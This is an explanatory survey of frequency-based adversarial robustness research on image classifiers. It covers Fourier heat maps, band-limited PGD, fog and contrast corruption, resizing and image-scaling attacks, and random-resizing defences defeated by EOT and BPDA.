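An ordinary model learns any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people cannot see. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on images with the coarse structure filtered out. The models still classified more than half of the images correctly, using detail so faint that the researchers had to amplify it to make it visible. When the researchers instead filtered out the fine detail, leaving only blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

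Fine detail is easy to attack because photographs contain so little of it. A small perturbation can outweigh an image's fine detail while hardly changing its coarse structure.

A linear classifier with two features illustrates the effect of adversarial training. Suppose the coarse feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the fine feature is +0.1 or −0.1, and their weights are 1 and 3. A clean image has a margin of 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The worst perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.3 is proportional to the weights, so 90% of its energy (its squared length) goes into the fine feature. It lowers the margin by 0.3 × √(1² + 3²) = 0.95, to 0.35. A classifier that ignores the fine feature has a clean margin of only 1, but its margin under attack is 0.7. Adversarial training therefore reduces the weight on the fine feature, even though that feature carries information about the class. This may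 be one reason clean accuracy falls.

An attacker then has to change the coarse feature, so the perturbations should become coarser too. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against an ordinary network were spread evenly over all frequencies, while those against an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, much like photographs. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was less sensitive to high frequencies than an ordinary one.

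### The Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows how often a model makes mistakes when someone adds a regular wave pattern to its images. Yin and colleagues make one as follows:

1. Choose a spatial frequency and a direction, and generate the matching pattern of light and dark waves.
2. Scale the pattern to a fixed ℓ2 length. They used 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet.
3. Add the pattern to each colour channel of a test image, choosing at random whether to swap its light and dark parts.
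4. Do this for many images and record the error rate. For CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 images.
5. Repeat for every frequency and direction, and plot the error rates as colours on a square, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

A pattern with a length of 4 is a larger disturbance than the usual budget allows, since shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of only 1.7. A 32 by 32 image has about 500 distinct patterns, so a map based on 1,000 images takes about half a million forward passes. It takes no backward passes, so a customer can also make a map for a closed model that returns only labels.

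The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained one made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the very lowest. The low-frequency difference was clearer with random noise of length 8 that contained only the lowest frequencies, where the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

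A heat map measures the average effect of noise patterns that aren't tailored to the image or the model. An attacker would tailor the pattern to both, so a model can look safe at some frequency on the map and still be easy to attack there.

### PGD restricted to a frequency band

To measure the worst case at each frequency, a tester can run PGD but allow it to use only some frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, filter the input gradient before each step:

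xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( D⁻¹( M ⊙ D(∇ₓL) ) ) )

D is the discrete cosine transform, which converts a grid of pixel values into a grid of frequency strengths of the same size. M is a mask with ones for the frequencies in the chosen band and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. D⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels. The sign, the step size α and the projection Π work as in ordinary PGD. The tester runs the attack once for each band and compares the model's accuracy across bands, ideally alongside the accuracies of an ordinary model.

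Taking the sign of the filtered gradient puts some of the perturbation outside the frequency band, as Maiya and colleagues acknowledge. The sign function turns a smooth wave into a square one, and a square wave has about 19% of its energy at higher frequencies. The ℓ2 version of the attack avoids this because it scales the filtered gradient instead of taking its sign.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) applies the mask to the perturbation, during the search and after it. Masking can push the perturbation over its budget, so its size should be checked again afterwards. For example, removing the higher frequencies from a square wave of height ε leaves a smooth wave that peaks at 1.27ε.

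Unrestricted PGD can find any band-limited perturbation that stays within the budget, so with a perfect search, restricting the band could never make an attack more damaging. If a band-limited attack does more damage in a test, the unrestricted search was too weak, perhaps because it took too few steps or because the model's gradients are misleading. Since the budget allows both coarse and fine perturbations, a model with high robust accuracy must resist both kinds within that budget. A special weakness to coarse perturbations can appear only beyond the budget, or as a smaller improvement over an ordinary model.

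Sharma and colleagues ran such a test on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, with ten steps and a budget of 8/255:

| Lowest frequencies kept | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% |
| 24 × 24 | 48.1% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% |

Every restriction weakened the attack, as expected. These success rates apparently include the 12.9% of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. If so, the attack kept about a third of its effect while using only 16 of the 1,024 frequencies. The network's remaining weakness is therefore concentrated in coarse patterns, but an attacker still does better by using all the frequencies.

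### Fog and low contrast

Fog and low contrast change an image mainly at low frequencies, and severe cases change pixels by far more than the usual perturbation budget allows. Yin and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 common kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. Shot noise is the grain in photographs taken in poor light, and glass blur imitates frosted glass.

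| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| All 15 kinds | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

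Adversarial training helped against noise, blur and compression, which mostly affect fine detail, but it hurt performance in fog and at low contrast. Training on random noise also hurt performance in both conditions, and at low contrast it did much more harm than adversarial training.

The best-known figures for this harm come from Ford and colleagues, whom Yin's group quotes. With contrast change at the most severe of five levels, an ordinary network scored 85.66% accuracy and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 55.29%. With fog at the same level, they scored 76.58% and 44.17%. With contrast change at the mildest level, they scored 94.73% and 86.65%, a difference of 8 points, which is no larger than the difference on clean images.

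The average loss also depends on the ordinary network chosen for comparison. The adversarially trained network averaged 77.0% on low-contrast images in both papers. The ordinary network averaged 92.2% in the paper by Ford and colleagues, a difference of 15 points, and 82.3% in the one by Yin and colleagues, a difference of 5. The adversarially trained network did worse in both, but a drop of 30 points is typical only of very washed-out images.

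Frequency doesn't fully explain the weakness. Yin's group trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. On the heat map, this network resisted low frequencies better, but in the heaviest fog it scored 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary network. The researchers suggest that a model can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of what identifies an object. Low contrast may also be hard because it shrinks every difference in brightness, so a network that has learned to disregard small differences may have too little left to use.

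### The 2017 defences on ImageNet

Sharma and colleagues reported a greater weakness on ImageNet. They attacked an Inception ResNet v2 network trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses one-step attacks generated partly on other networks. They tested the network alone and behind each of the four best defences from a 2017 competition, which process the image before the network receives it. For comparison, they also attacked NASNet, an ordinary network.

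The budget was 16/255. The low-frequency attack could use only the lowest 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 frequencies, about 18% of them. The table shows how often ten-step attacks succeeded after transfer from other networks:

| Surrogates | Frequencies | Ordinary network | Defended network | Defended network with the winning 2017 defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary | All | 70% | 18% | 21% |
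| Three ordinary | Low | 65% | 46% | 48% |
| Three adversarially trained | All | 19% | 13% | 5.8% |
| Three adversarially trained | Low | 62% | 60% | 60% |

Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defended models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. This is correct with adversarially trained surrogates (60% and 62%). With ordinary surrogates, the defended network still had a 19-point advantage, down from 52 points against the unrestricted attack. The competition's winning defence added no protection against the low-frequency attacks.

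The attack worked better because it used low frequencies, not just because the search was smaller. Attacks that used an equal number of middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies did worse. However, the low-frequency perturbations were visible at this budget, so they would be a poor choice for an attacker who has to avoid notice.

These results are little guide to PGD training, because they come from networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which hardly resist multi-step white-box attacks at any frequency. Sharma's group considered two explanations for these networks' weakness to low-frequency perturbations. Robustness to such perturbations may be hard to achieve in general, or the training attacks may rarely have produced them. If the second explanation is correct, a stronger training attack should help.

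### Different results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Maiya and colleagues tested networks trained with stronger attacks and found no such gap on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. For ImageNet they used "free" adversarial training to save compute. They then divided the spectrum into 64 frequencies and attacked each network at one frequency at a time.

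The results on CIFAR-10 matched the pattern that Yin's group had described. The ordinary network was weakest at high frequencies and the adversarially trained one at low frequencies. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training did not change which frequencies were weak, but it improved accuracy under attack across the whole spectrum.

A second measurement may explain why. The perturbations that most affected an ordinary network were high-frequency on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet they were already in the low and middle range, and adversarial training concentrated them further. Networks trained on these two larger data sets therefore relied less on fine detail to begin with. In another experiment, Maiya's group deleted 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum from the training images. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2% for CIFAR-10, 10% for Tiny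 ImageNet and 35% for ImageNet.

Sharma and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 behaves differently because its images are too small to contain a wide range of frequencies. Maiya's group tested this by shrinking the ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet images and training new networks on them. The pattern did not change, so something other than image size, such as the content of the pictures, must be responsible. The pattern also held with VGG-16, an older convolutional design, and under ℓ2 attacks.

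The disagreement with Yin and colleagues is smaller than it first appears, because they had no adversarially trained ImageNet model to test. Their ImageNet heat maps compared ordinary training with training on images altered by random noise or in other ways. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), a study of attacks on face recognition, did compare ordinary and adversarial training on ImageNet.

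*Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* showed that perturbations made on an adversarially trained ImageNet model had more low-frequency energy than those made on an ordinary one. This fits the further concentration Maiya and colleagues observed.

A model can improve at every frequency but improve most at high frequencies, so that its remaining weakness is at low ones. There is therefore good evidence for CIFAR-10 that adversarial training protects mainly against fine-grained noise. For ImageNet, the best evidence suggests broader protection, but it comes mostly from one group and from small networks.

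### Transformers and CLIP

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. Transformers, which split the image into patches and compare them with each other, seem to have different weaknesses.

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) blurred attacked images with a filter, then gradually let more detail through. For ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose to about 40%, because the extra detail helped recognition. It then fell to zero as the filter let through the frequencies that carried the attack. For transformers, the decline began earlier, at low and middle frequencies.

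Blurring removes useful detail along with the perturbation, so the results are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues therefore also swapped frequency bands between the clean and attacked versions of the same image. The attacked image's middle and high frequencies caused most of the errors in an ordinary ResNet-18, while its low and middle frequencies caused most of them in an adversarially trained one. The group adversarially trained only convolutional networks, so anyone who trains a transformer should measure its weak bands rather than assume the same shift.

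*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP is most sensitive to middle and high frequencies. An attack restricted to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and it left visible wavy marks. Many CLIP encoders are transformers, so this is somewhat at odds with the results of Chen's group, but the training data differ greatly and the two groups divide the spectrum differently.

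Nie and colleagues use this sensitivity to detect attacks. They blur each image slightly and measure how much its embedding changes, which is very little for a clean image and a lot for an attacked one. When the change is large, their method adjusts the image's pixels to move its embedding toward that of the blurred version. Under a strong attack, the method's average accuracy on 16 data sets was 18.1 points higher than that of the best earlier method. The check would probably work less well with an adversarially trained encoder, because perturbations against such encoders tend to be coarser and a slight blur would not remove them.

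### Relying on coarse structure is not enough

If robust models rely on coarse structure, teaching a model to use coarse structure might make it robust without training it on attacks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using networks that gain some robustness without adversarial training.

They started with seven networks trained to match activity in different parts of the human visual system, plus four control networks. To measure reliance, they calculated how much of the energy of successful PGD perturbations fell into each frequency band. They then compared these shares with robustness across the networks:

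| Cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

People depend mainly on the band from 28 to 56 cycles to recognise objects. The negative correlation at 7 to 14 cycles shows that lower frequencies are not always better.

Shao and colleagues next trained networks to rely on particular frequency bands by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Training networks to rely on the band from 28 to 56 cycles did not make them more robust and sometimes made them less so, despite the correlation of 0.98. Training them to rely on low frequencies made them modestly more robust, although it changed their reliance much more than matching brain activity had. The group concluded that the change in reliance is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust.

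The study did not cover adversarial training, but Huang and colleagues found something similar with diffusion models. A classifier built on a diffusion model's internal features was as insensitive to high frequencies as a robust model. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary classifier, but still needed adversarial training to compete with robust models. A heat map that shows little sensitivity to fine detail therefore cannot replace a measurement of robust accuracy.

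### Training within chosen frequency bands

A trainer who finds that a network is weak in one frequency band can restrict the training attack to that band. Maiya and colleagues did this with four broad bands and then with each of the 64 frequencies separately. The networks resisted attacks at the frequencies used in training, including low ones. Training at middle or high frequencies also protected against attacks at a fairly wide range of other frequencies, while training at low frequencies protected against fewer.

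The success at low frequencies that Maiya's group reports is compatible with the findings of Yin and colleagues, although Maiya's group presents it as a contradiction. The network that Yin's group trained on fog-like noise did become more robust to low-frequency patterns, but it failed in actual fog, which Maiya's group did not test.

Instead of choosing one band, a trainer can give the low and high halves of the spectrum different weights:

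δ = λ · α · sign(∇L_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(∇L_high)

Here ∇L_low and ∇L_high are the input gradient after low-pass and high-pass filtering, and λ sets the share of low frequencies. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a higher λ made the networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, however, robustness dropped sharply at λ = 0.9, probably because the attack gave too little weight to middle frequencies that still mattered. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, because high frequencies matter more there.

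The best value of λ therefore depends on the data, and a trainer has to find it by experiment. Ordinary PGD is the simpler choice for robustness to the whole budget, because it already searches for the most damaging frequencies. Band weighting is more useful for trading some robustness for clean accuracy. On every data set except CIFAR-10, networks trained mainly on high-frequency perturbations had the better clean accuracy.

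Varied training images work better than adversarial training against ordinary fog and poor contrast. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image changes during training. After they removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair, the network still scored 95.3% on low-contrast images and 94.6% in fog. Its average over all 15 kinds of damage was 86.1%, compared with 81.0% for adversarial training. These results don't show that the network resists attacks, which AutoAugment does not train for.

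### Training on semantic edits

Some coarse changes alter pixels by more than any small pixel budget allows. A semantic edit, for example, changes something meaningful in the picture, such as a person's age, pose or lighting. *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of adversarial training against such edits for face recognition, where the model decides whether two photographs show the same person.

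The BoundStyle attack uses an image generator that produces faces from a list of numbers called a latent code. The attack first finds the code that reproduces a given photograph, then changes the code step by step until the recognition model no longer matches the generated face to another photograph of the same person. The budget, β, limits the ℓ2 length of the change to the code, not to the pixels. More than 90% of the energy of the resulting pixel changes is at low frequencies.

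The defence, StyleAT, trains on clean faces, faces edited with a three-step version of BoundStyle, and edited faces with a PGD perturbation on top. The table shows how often a ResNet model still recognised the person under the full 30-step attack when the attacker knew the model and the defence. LFW and VGG-Face are collections of face photographs. The second column shows how often the 181 participants in a human test recognised the person. They scored about 85% on unedited pairs.

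| β | People | LFW, ordinary | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, ordinary | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8% | 93.5% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| 1.5 | 57.3% | 83.8% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |

StyleAT helped at every budget without lowering accuracy on clean photographs. The gains reached 13.5 points on LFW but were smaller on VGG-Face. Shapira and colleagues also report gains of up to 50.9 points, but those come from tests where the attacker did not know about the defence.

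The results for large edits are hard to interpret because people recognised only a third of the faces at β = 3. The edit may have changed the apparent identity, so a model that reports a different person is not clearly wrong. StyleAT gained 4 to 5 points on the smallest edits, which are the fairest test. The test sets were also small, with 216 pairs of photographs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face.

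When Shapira's group added PGD training to StyleAT, accuracy under BoundStyle, an attack that makes large semantic edits, changed by between −1.2 and +0.9 points. Accuracy under DiffPrivate, which mixes semantic edits with fine pixel noise, rose by up to 9.3 points. The PGD training used a large budget of 24/255, so a small budget does not explain why it failed to help against BoundStyle. The group did not test a model trained on pixel perturbations alone, but these results suggest that robustness to pixel noise does not extend to large semantic edits.

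The method takes a lot of compute. Finding the latent codes and tuning the generator for about 52,000 training pairs took nine GPU-days. Each training run then took about four days on eight GPUs, and the group needed several runs to find good settings. The method also needs a generator that can reproduce the images accurately. Good generators exist for faces, but one may not be available for images that show many kinds of objects.

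## What resizing does to an attacked image

Almost every resizing method computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones. So, apart from rounding, resizing an attacked image gives the same result as resizing the clean image and the perturbation separately and then adding them. This lets us study how resizing changes the perturbation by itself.

### Halving a perturbation of 8/255

Suppose an attacker raises or lowers every pixel value in an image by 8 brightness levels out of 255, and software then halves the image's width and height. Each new pixel replaces a 2-by-2 block of old ones.

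With averaging, the new pixel's perturbation is the mean of the four old ones. If the perturbation is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, every block contains +8, −8, −8 and +8, which cancel to zero. If the signs are random and independent, they cancel only partly. On average, 6 blocks in 16 have a mean of 0, 8 have a mean of +4 or −4, and 2 have a mean of +8 or −8, so the means have a standard deviation of 4. If the attacker has brightened every pixel by 8, the new pixel is also 8 brighter.

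Nearest-neighbour sampling takes one pixel from the same position in every block. The checkerboard perturbation has the same sign at all of those positions, so aliasing turns the finest possible pattern into a uniform shift, making the whole small image 8 levels brighter or 8 levels darker.

| Perturbation of ±8/255 | After 2×2 averaging | After nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | Zero | Uniform shift of 8/255 |
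| Independent random signs | Random, standard deviation 4/255 | Random signs, still ±8/255 |
| Two-pixel checkerboard, squares matching the blocks | One-pixel checkerboard, ±8/255 | One-pixel checkerboard, ±8/255 |
| Two-pixel checkerboard, moved one pixel diagonally | Zero | One-pixel checkerboard, ±8/255 |
| Uniform shift | Uniform shift of 8/255 | Uniform shift of 8/255 |

The two-pixel checkerboard shows that alignment matters too. Averaging either preserves it completely or erases it, depending on where the blocks happen to fall.

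Shrinking an image more widens the gap between fine and coarse perturbations. Averaging blocks of k by k pixels divides the standard deviation of a random-sign perturbation by k. If the perturbation starts at 8/255 per pixel, shrinking the image to an eighth of its width reduces that standard deviation to 1/255, while a uniform shift of the same size stays at 8/255.

### Filters and frequency

Averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels along the direction of any wave multiplies the wave's height by |cos(πf)|, where f is its frequency in cycles per pixel. A wave that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 98% of its height, one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 71%, and one that repeats every 2 pixels disappears.

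An image shrunk to half its width and height can't represent waves that repeat in fewer than 4 of the original pixels. Whatever averaging leaves of them reappears as a false, longer wave, an effect called aliasing. For example, a wave that repeats every 3 pixels keeps half its amplitude after averaging and reappears with a period of 6 original pixels. Averaging therefore reduces aliasing but doesn't prevent it, and nearest-neighbour sampling doesn't reduce it at all. In general, coarse perturbations survive any ordinary resize, while fine ones survive only to the extent that the filter lets them through, and may become coarser.

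Plain bilinear resizing can act like averaging or like nearest-neighbour sampling, depending on the reduction factor. When it halves an image, each new pixel falls midway between four old ones, so the result equals 2×2 averaging. When it shrinks an image to a third, each new pixel can fall exactly on the middle pixel of a 3×3 block, and the other eight have no effect. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively use nearest-neighbour sampling when the reduction factor is an odd whole number. A one-pixel checkerboard of strength 8/255 then keeps its full strength, whereas averaging all nine pixels would reduce it to about 0.9/255.

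In an image-scaling attack, an attacker who isn't limited to small pixel changes rewrites only the pixels that the resizing software will sample. The ignored pixels keep the large picture looking roughly normal, while the small one shows something else. Adversarial training doesn't help, because the network may classify the small picture correctly. The remedy is to resize with a method that uses every pixel. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* found such attacks ineffective with antialiasing turned on, since the attacker would have to change much more of the original image.

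### Random resizing as a defence

If resizing weakens fine perturbations, it might serve as a defence that takes little computation. Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), without retraining any network. They resized each image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size between 299 and 330, then padded it with zeros to 331 by 331, placing the image at random within the frame. This can produce 12,528 different versions of one image.

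They used 5,000 ImageNet images that all four of their networks classified correctly. The random resizing cost little on clean images, lowering the accuracy of Inception v3 from 100% to 97.3%. They then attacked with FGSM and with two many-step methods, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which look for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the answer. The last column of the table is for an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to fool 21 fixed combinations of size and position at once, on 500 of the images:

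| Attack on Inception v3 | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attack on 21 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

Even the smallest possible resize had a large effect. Xie's team attacked 330 by 330 pixel images, then enlarged them to 331 by 331. Inception v3's accuracy rose from 2.6% to 99.4% under DeepFool and from 2.6% to 97.8% under Carlini–Wagner. Under FGSM at 10/255, a single-step attack, it rose only from 36.4% to 51.0%, so most of the attack's effect remained.

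Changing an image's size by even one pixel in 330 shifts the new grid against the old one by a little more with each pixel, up to a whole pixel at the far edge. Near the middle of the image, new pixels fall halfway between old ones, so bilinear resizing averages the old pixels on either side, and stripes one pixel wide cancel out.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference between the attacks to overfitting, since many small steps fit the perturbation closely to one network and one exact input. That is probably part of the reason, but DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are also designed to push an image only just past the boundary between two classes, so weakening the perturbation slightly can be enough to return the image to its original class. An attack that uses the full perturbation allowed can be weakened more before it fails.

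Later tests support this second explanation. In *IRAD*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2023) put the same random resizing in front of ordinary networks and attacked them with AutoAttack, again without adapting the attack to the defence. Accuracy was only 19.8% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, and 6.9% on CIFAR-10 with 8/255. The scores of 97% and 98% seem to depend heavily on using attacks that stop as soon as they succeed.

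Cao's group also ran an experiment that separates the effect of filtering from that of movement. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack and then shifted the sampling grid by 1.5 pixels in both directions. With bilinear sampling, each new pixel was the average of four old ones, and accuracy under attack rose from zero to 42.3%. With nearest-neighbour sampling, which moves the picture by whole pixels and averages nothing, accuracy was 0.9%. The improvement therefore came from the averaging, which also weakens the checkerboard. Averaging blurred the pictures too, and clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 85.2%.

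Cropping and enlarging an image works in a similar way. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) took 30 random 90-by-90-pixel crops from each 224-by-224 image, enlarged them to full size and averaged the network's predictions. The network classified 40% to 60% of attacked images correctly, compared with 76% of clean images without the defence. The attacker knew the network's weights but didn't know that the images would be cropped.

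*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) reports that shrinking images to 0.9 times their size and then restoring them to their original size cut an attack's success rate on a vision-language model from 92% to 10%.

Xie's team combined random resizing with a network trained by ensemble adversarial training and came second of 107 teams in the 2017 contest. The combination classified 92.4% of images correctly over 156 attacks, compared with 77.3% for the trained network alone. This shows that random resizing helps against attackers who don't know which defense is in use.

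### Attacking through a known resize

The trouble starts when the attacker expects the resize. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that rescaling is linear and therefore differentiable, so an attacker with access to the pipeline can treat the resize as one more layer of the network. If the matrix R turns the large image x into the small image z = Rx, the chain rule gives the input gradient for the large image:

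∇ₓL = Rᵀ ∇_zL

With 2×2 averaging, each of the four old pixels receives a quarter of the derivative of the new one. The four derivatives have the same sign, so FGSM moves all four pixels the same way. The changes don't cancel in the average, and the new pixel moves by the full 8/255. Any perturbation of the small image within an ℓ∞ budget can be produced in the large one, within the same budget, by copying each value into its block. A fixed averaging resize therefore doesn't reduce this attacker's power unless some of the pixels are already black or white. With nearest-neighbour sampling, the attacker can leave three pixels in four unchanged, because their derivatives are zero.

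Some processing steps, such as JPEG compression, have no useful derivative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gets around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the step normally on the forward pass and replaces it with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass, often by treating the image as unchanged. The resulting gradients are inexact, but they are good enough over many iterations.

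### Expectation over transformation

A random resize seems harder to attack, because the attacker can't know which size the software will choose. He can, however, look for a perturbation that works on average over all of them:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E over t of [ L(θ, t(x + δ), y) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as resizing and padding. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step of PGD the attacker draws a new set of transformations, backpropagates through each and averages the results. With 30 draws per step, the attack takes 30 times as much computation as ordinary PGD.

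This method is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues invented it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to attack physical objects, which cameras photograph from changing distances and angles. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. They also attacked 1,000 flat images, choosing a random wrong class for each, and applied 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and noise to every attacked image. On average, the network gave the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of the combinations and the right class for 0.9%. It classified the unattacked images correctly 70% of the time under the same kinds of transformations.

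The attack that produced those images penalised visible differences instead of setting a fixed perturbation budget. The team found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. A defender who randomises more therefore makes the attack harder, but that may not be enough to stop it within a normal budget.

Xie and colleagues used random resizing as a defence and called an attack on all 12,528 versions of an image "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence by using only a random sample of versions at each step of the attack, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). With a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, they made Inception v3 give a randomly chosen wrong class for every image. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on ten random resizes out of ten. The network's accuracy fell to 0.0%,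 compared with 32.8% under the strongest attack that Xie's team had tried, which had overfitted to its 21 fixed versions. EOT also defeated the random crops used by Guo's team.

### How little randomness a resize adds

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, went back to these broken defences and asked whether EOT had been necessary. They repeated the attacks with a single random draw per step:

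| Defence | Gradients computed with EOT | Success | Gradients computed without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Guo's input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |

An ordinary attack of 200 steps defeated random resizing. Each step used a new random resize, so the attack averaged over resizes across its steps rather than within each one. Xie's attackers failed because they used only fixed versions of the image, not because they lacked computing power.

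EOT helps against stronger randomness. Gao's team tested a network that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the brightness range, to every image. Using 1,000 gradients in total, attacks with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for attacks with 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

A second problem with more randomness is that random resizing works as a defence only to the extent that it changes the network's answers, and it then changes them on clean images too. Developers usually address this by training the network on randomly transformed images and taking a majority vote over several random versions of each image, but both fixes also make the network easier to attack.

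Gao and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1, which imitates a transformation that both scatters and displaces the inputs. If the attacker can move an input by 0.5 and the added number has a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give these results:

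| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Defence, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Defence, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Defence, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

In the third column, which shows the measure that papers on such defences tend to report, the defence seems to help a little until the majority vote removes the gain. In the last column, the defended classifier gets fewer inputs right under attack than the undefended one, because it already misclassified so many before the attack. This is a toy example, and a real network could behave differently, but anyone reading a robustness score for a random defence should check whether it leaves out the images that the defence itself causes the classifier to get wrong.

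Experiments on photographs gave similar results. Gao's team applied up to six random transformations to images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images brought its clean accuracy back above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

The team found that random preprocessing still hampers an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can submit only a few images. Even so, the attacker may be able to work out the preprocessing from the model's outputs and simulate it locally, unless the defender keeps changing it. Random resizing makes damaging perturbations harder to find but leaves them in place, whereas adversarial training changes the network so that fewer of them exist.

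### Learned resampling

IRAD, which Cao's group built after their experiments with shifted grids, uses two networks to resample the image. One represents the image as a continuous surface, so that a colour can be read at any position, including between pixels. The other, SampleNet, calculates how far to move the sampling point for each pixel. The group trained both on pairs of clean and attacked images to make the resampled image as close as possible to the clean one. IRAD is a kind of purifier, because it leaves the classifier unchanged.

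The results on CIFAR-10 depend almost entirely on the attacker. All used a budget of 8/255, and clean accuracy with IRAD was 91.7%:

| Attacker | Accuracy with IRAD |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 89.7% |
| BPDA on IRAD and the classifier | 74.3% |
| AutoAttack on IRAD and the classifier together | 0.0% |

The zero is the figure that matters, because an attacker who knows the defence can backpropagate through IRAD, as through other purifiers, and has no reason to settle for the BPDA approximation behind the 74.3%. Cao and colleagues deserve credit for running the stronger attack and reporting the result, since many papers on such defences test only the weaker one.

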